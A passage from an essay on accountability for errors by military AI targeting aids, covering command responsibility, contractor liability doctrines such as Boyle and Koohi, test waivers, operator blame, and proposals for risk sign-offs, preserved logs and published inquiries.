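The usual reply to Sparrow is that armed forces already know to hold the commander responsible. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, expects militaries to assign responsibility for autonomous systems to commanders and operators, as they do when ships run aground or planes crash. Kahn points out that responsibility doesn't require direct control. Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer handles the launch more safely, but they are still responsible for the aircraft.

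For example, in 2017 sailors on the destroyer USS John S. McCain lost track of which touch-screen console was steering, and the ship hit a tanker near Singapore, killing ten of the destroyer's crew. The Navy dismissed the admiral commanding the fleet, then prosecuted the captain and a chief petty officer who had been responsible for training sailors on the controls. Command responsibility can therefore extend well above a ship's captain. Federal accident investigators also criticized the design of the controls, but no one is known to have been punished for approving it.

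In law, command responsibility is much narrower. It makes commanders criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing war crimes and did not prevent or punish those crimes. Software is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. An honest mistake usually isn't a war crime, because prosecutors must show intent or, before some courts, recklessness. Any prosecution over Minab would therefore depend heavily on what the people who approved the strike knew about the building.

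Criminal law has the same limit when no AI is involved. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Investigators found human errors made worse by equipment failures. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as removal from command and letters of reprimand, but brought no criminal charges because it judged the attack unintentional. Critics found this response far too lenient. The case still shows that a military willing to do so can discipline many people for one mistaken strike.

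Command responsibility ensures that someone can be held responsible, but that person may not be the one who judged the system fit. The captain of the Vincennes did not choose Aegis's displays, and the Patriot crews did not write the criteria for recognizing a missile.

### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper to describe how the human nearest an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person who takes the blame can similarly protect the technology and the institutions behind it. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose instruments misled them during the 1979 accident.

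The Vincennes case partly fits the description. The inquiry cleared the machine and faulted the crew for missing something the display made hard to see, but the Navy then protected the crew as well. The Patriot case fits less well, since both inquiries criticized the system, its procedures and its training. In military cases, the person nearest the weapon may be blamed for an error without being punished. This is kinder to that person, but everyone else still escapes scrutiny, because an inquiry that stops at "human error" doesn't establish who approved the display.

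People can also be too quick to blame the machine. GZERO Media observes that AI has become a focus when things go wrong, even without evidence that anyone used it, and gives Minab as an example. A headquarters that failed to keep its database up to date would benefit if the public blamed an algorithm. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) describes a similar habit of attributing failures to either "design faults" or "user error," which overlooks the integrators who work between designers and users.

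Whether an operator had real control depends partly on the time available. An officer who has to review 200 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each. If the officer approves a school as a target, the officer has made a mistake, but the person who set the number of targets and reviewers made that kind of mistake likely.

### Why suppliers are hard to sue

American military suppliers worry much less than ordinary manufacturers about lawsuits over dangerous designs because of the government contractor defense, which the Supreme Court established in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned after a crash because the escape hatch opened outward and he could not push it open against the water. His father could not sue the government, since an earlier ruling bars suits over injuries in military service, so he sued the helicopter's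 manufacturer.

The Court decided that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The reasoning is that military designs often trade safety against other aims, and juries shouldn't second-guess the officials who made the trade. This partly follows the principle. If an official chose setting A for the aid and accepted 45 wrongly flagged civilian objects, it would be strange to let someone sue the engineer for delivering what the official chose.

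The third condition gives a company a good reason to report faults it has found, but a weaker reason to look for more. Suppose a firm could test the aid in snow for $200,000, with a 30% chance of finding a fault that would cost $5 million to fix. The expected cost of testing, including any repair, is $1.7 million. If the firm skips the test, it has no known danger to report and may keep its defense. A contract that required snow tests would remove this advantage. Under the False Claims Act, a firm that knowingly misreports the results can owe the government three times its loss, so lying about a test is much riskier for the firm than not running one.

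It isn't clear how well the defense fits AI. Officials can approve a drawing of a hatch, but nobody can write precise specifications for the millions of numbers inside a neural network. A contract might specify only that the aid must label 90% of vehicles correctly, and a court could decide that the company, not the government, made the design choices. A language model that a firm built for the public and the Pentagon deployed within 30 days of release looks even less like a government design.

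Suppliers may have a second protection in combat. Relatives of people who died on Flight 655 sued the US government and the companies that built Aegis, alleging defects in the system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims. It held that in combat neither the military nor its suppliers owe a duty of care to the people American forces fire at, even by mistake. Courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends, but under the reasoning in *Koohi*, families in Minab would have little chance of winning a suit against Palantir or Anthropic, whatever the inquiry finds.

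Besides lawsuits, engineers face pressure from the Pentagon, which can cancel a contract, and from employees, who may resign. But both responses depend on someone learning that the software contributed to an error, and classification keeps most people outside the government from finding out.

### Testers and officials who waive tests

Testers and the officials who overrule them face even less legal risk. Federal law generally protects government employees from personal lawsuits over negligence at work and bars most suits against the government over policy choices and combat. Military officers can face charges for dereliction of duty, but most civilian officials can't. A civilian who waives a test of the aid therefore mainly risks an awkward hearing or dismissal, and may have left before anyone fires on the wrong vehicle.

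Punishing testers only for passing bad systems would make them too slow to pass good ones. No one can identify the soldiers who died waiting for a good system, so no one would blame the testers for the delay. It would be better to judge testers on whether they reported what they had and had not tested, because they control that completely.

Testers may now be penalized for looking too closely rather than for missing faults. Critics say the plan to oversee Golden Dome helped trigger the 2025 cuts to the operational test office. A tester's report can later be compared with events, but an official who waives a test may leave no measurement to compare. The waiver is then the only evidence of the official's judgment, which is a strong reason to require a written one that names the missing test and the official who waived it.

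### Whether operators would take the blame

If operators' trust became the decisive standard, as Plummer wants, the vendor, the program manager and the defense secretary could all deflect blame for any disaster by saying that the soldiers had tried the system and approved it.

Soldiers could honestly and carefully approve an AI aid that makes a rare error, because a short trial seldom reveals one. If the aid later mistook an ambulance for a tank, holding the soldiers responsible for approving it would punish them for lacking evidence that only testers could have collected.

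Blaming operators would also distort their judgment. Suppose soldiers make 20 errors in 100 sightings without the aid and 10 with it. If they are held responsible for errors made after they approve the aid, but not for errors made under the old method, refusing it is safest for their careers. Others might approve whatever their commander likes and hope that nothing goes wrong. In either case, the assessment would no longer show whether operators trust the aid.

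Clark and McLemore accept this burden more openly. They want trained military operators, not vendors, to certify what an AI system can do and on which missions, and to be accountable for what it does. These certifiers would be experts educated in AI, more like military test pilots than ordinary gunners. It would be fair to hold them accountable for a certificate if they had access to test data, enough time and the power to refuse certification, but it would not be fair to hold a platoon accountable in the same way after a week's trial.

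Giving operators a veto avoids most of the problem. A platoon that uses its veto is only reporting that it doesn't want to fight with the aid, and not using the veto doesn't certify anything. Operators should still answer for their own decisions, such as relying on the aid's labels in smoke after a clear warning not to.

### Sharing responsibility

Santoro proposes holding everyone in the chain accountable, but to different degrees. Military law already distinguishes mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing. An engineer who followed sound procedures in good faith would bear a different responsibility from one who ignored a known failure, and a procurement officer who skipped basic checks would bear more than one who evaluated the system rigorously. This would treat people fairly, but someone would first have to establish how each person acted.

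After an accident, Clark and McLemore would ask whether the unit used an appropriate AI system, whether it used the system correctly, and whether the system did anything unexpected. Depending on the answers, very different people could be responsible if, for example, a gunner relied on an AI aid in smoke and destroyed a friendly truck.

| What the records show | Who has most to answer for |
|---|---|
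| The gunner knew to ignore labels in smoke and had time to look again | The gunner |
| The commander told crews to fire on every "tank" label without checking | The commander |
| The integrator lowered the threshold after the test and told nobody | The integrator |
| The company knew that the aid failed in smoke and hid it | The company |
| Testers never ran the aid in smoke but reported it ready for all weather | The testers |
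| Testers reported 60% accuracy in smoke, and an official approved its use there anyway | The official |

Requiring officials to sign for the risks they accept would fill in much of this table before an accident. Britain's policy already requires someone to accept an AI system's risks. The Pentagon's safety standard for military equipment, MIL-STD-882E, has a similar rule for physical hazards. A program manager can accept a medium risk, but only a service's top acquisition official can accept a high one. A representative of the users must formally agree to the more serious risks. This step in the safety process does not approve the system for fielding, but it gives users a say without leaving them solely responsible for the risk. Extending the rule to software that recommends targets would record who accepted the risk of a wrong recommendation. Each signature should cover one version of the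 system, one setting and one set of conditions, and should expire when any of these changes.

Investigators need preserved logs to compare what people signed with what happened. Without Aegis's recordings, they would have had only the crew's sincere but mistaken memories that the aircraft was diving, and might have blamed the machine. For a system like Maven, the log would also need to show where each piece of data came from, how old it was, and what the reviewer saw before approving. Someone other than the unit and the vendor should hold a copy, since both may have reason to get rid of the log.

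People may hide mistakes if investigators will use every admission against them. The US Air Force therefore runs two inquiries after a serious crash. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality so that it can find the cause quickly, and the Air Force can't use their statements to punish them. A separate board gathers evidence that the Air Force can publish and use in legal proceedings. The same arrangement could work for AI errors, including near misses.

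Investigators also have to look for errors that nobody reports. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards," not whether a person or a machine decides. He added that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. A contract could require Maven to warn reviewers when a target's record is older than the latest satellite image. If officials left that requirement out, investigators could ask them why.

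Finally, the findings have to be published while people can still act on them. The Pentagon published a redacted report on the Kunduz hospital attack within seven months. Nearly nine months after Minab, it had published nothing, and units were still using Maven. Congress could set a deadline for an unclassified summary of any strike that kills many civilians, and have an inspector general write it if the Pentagon misses the deadline.
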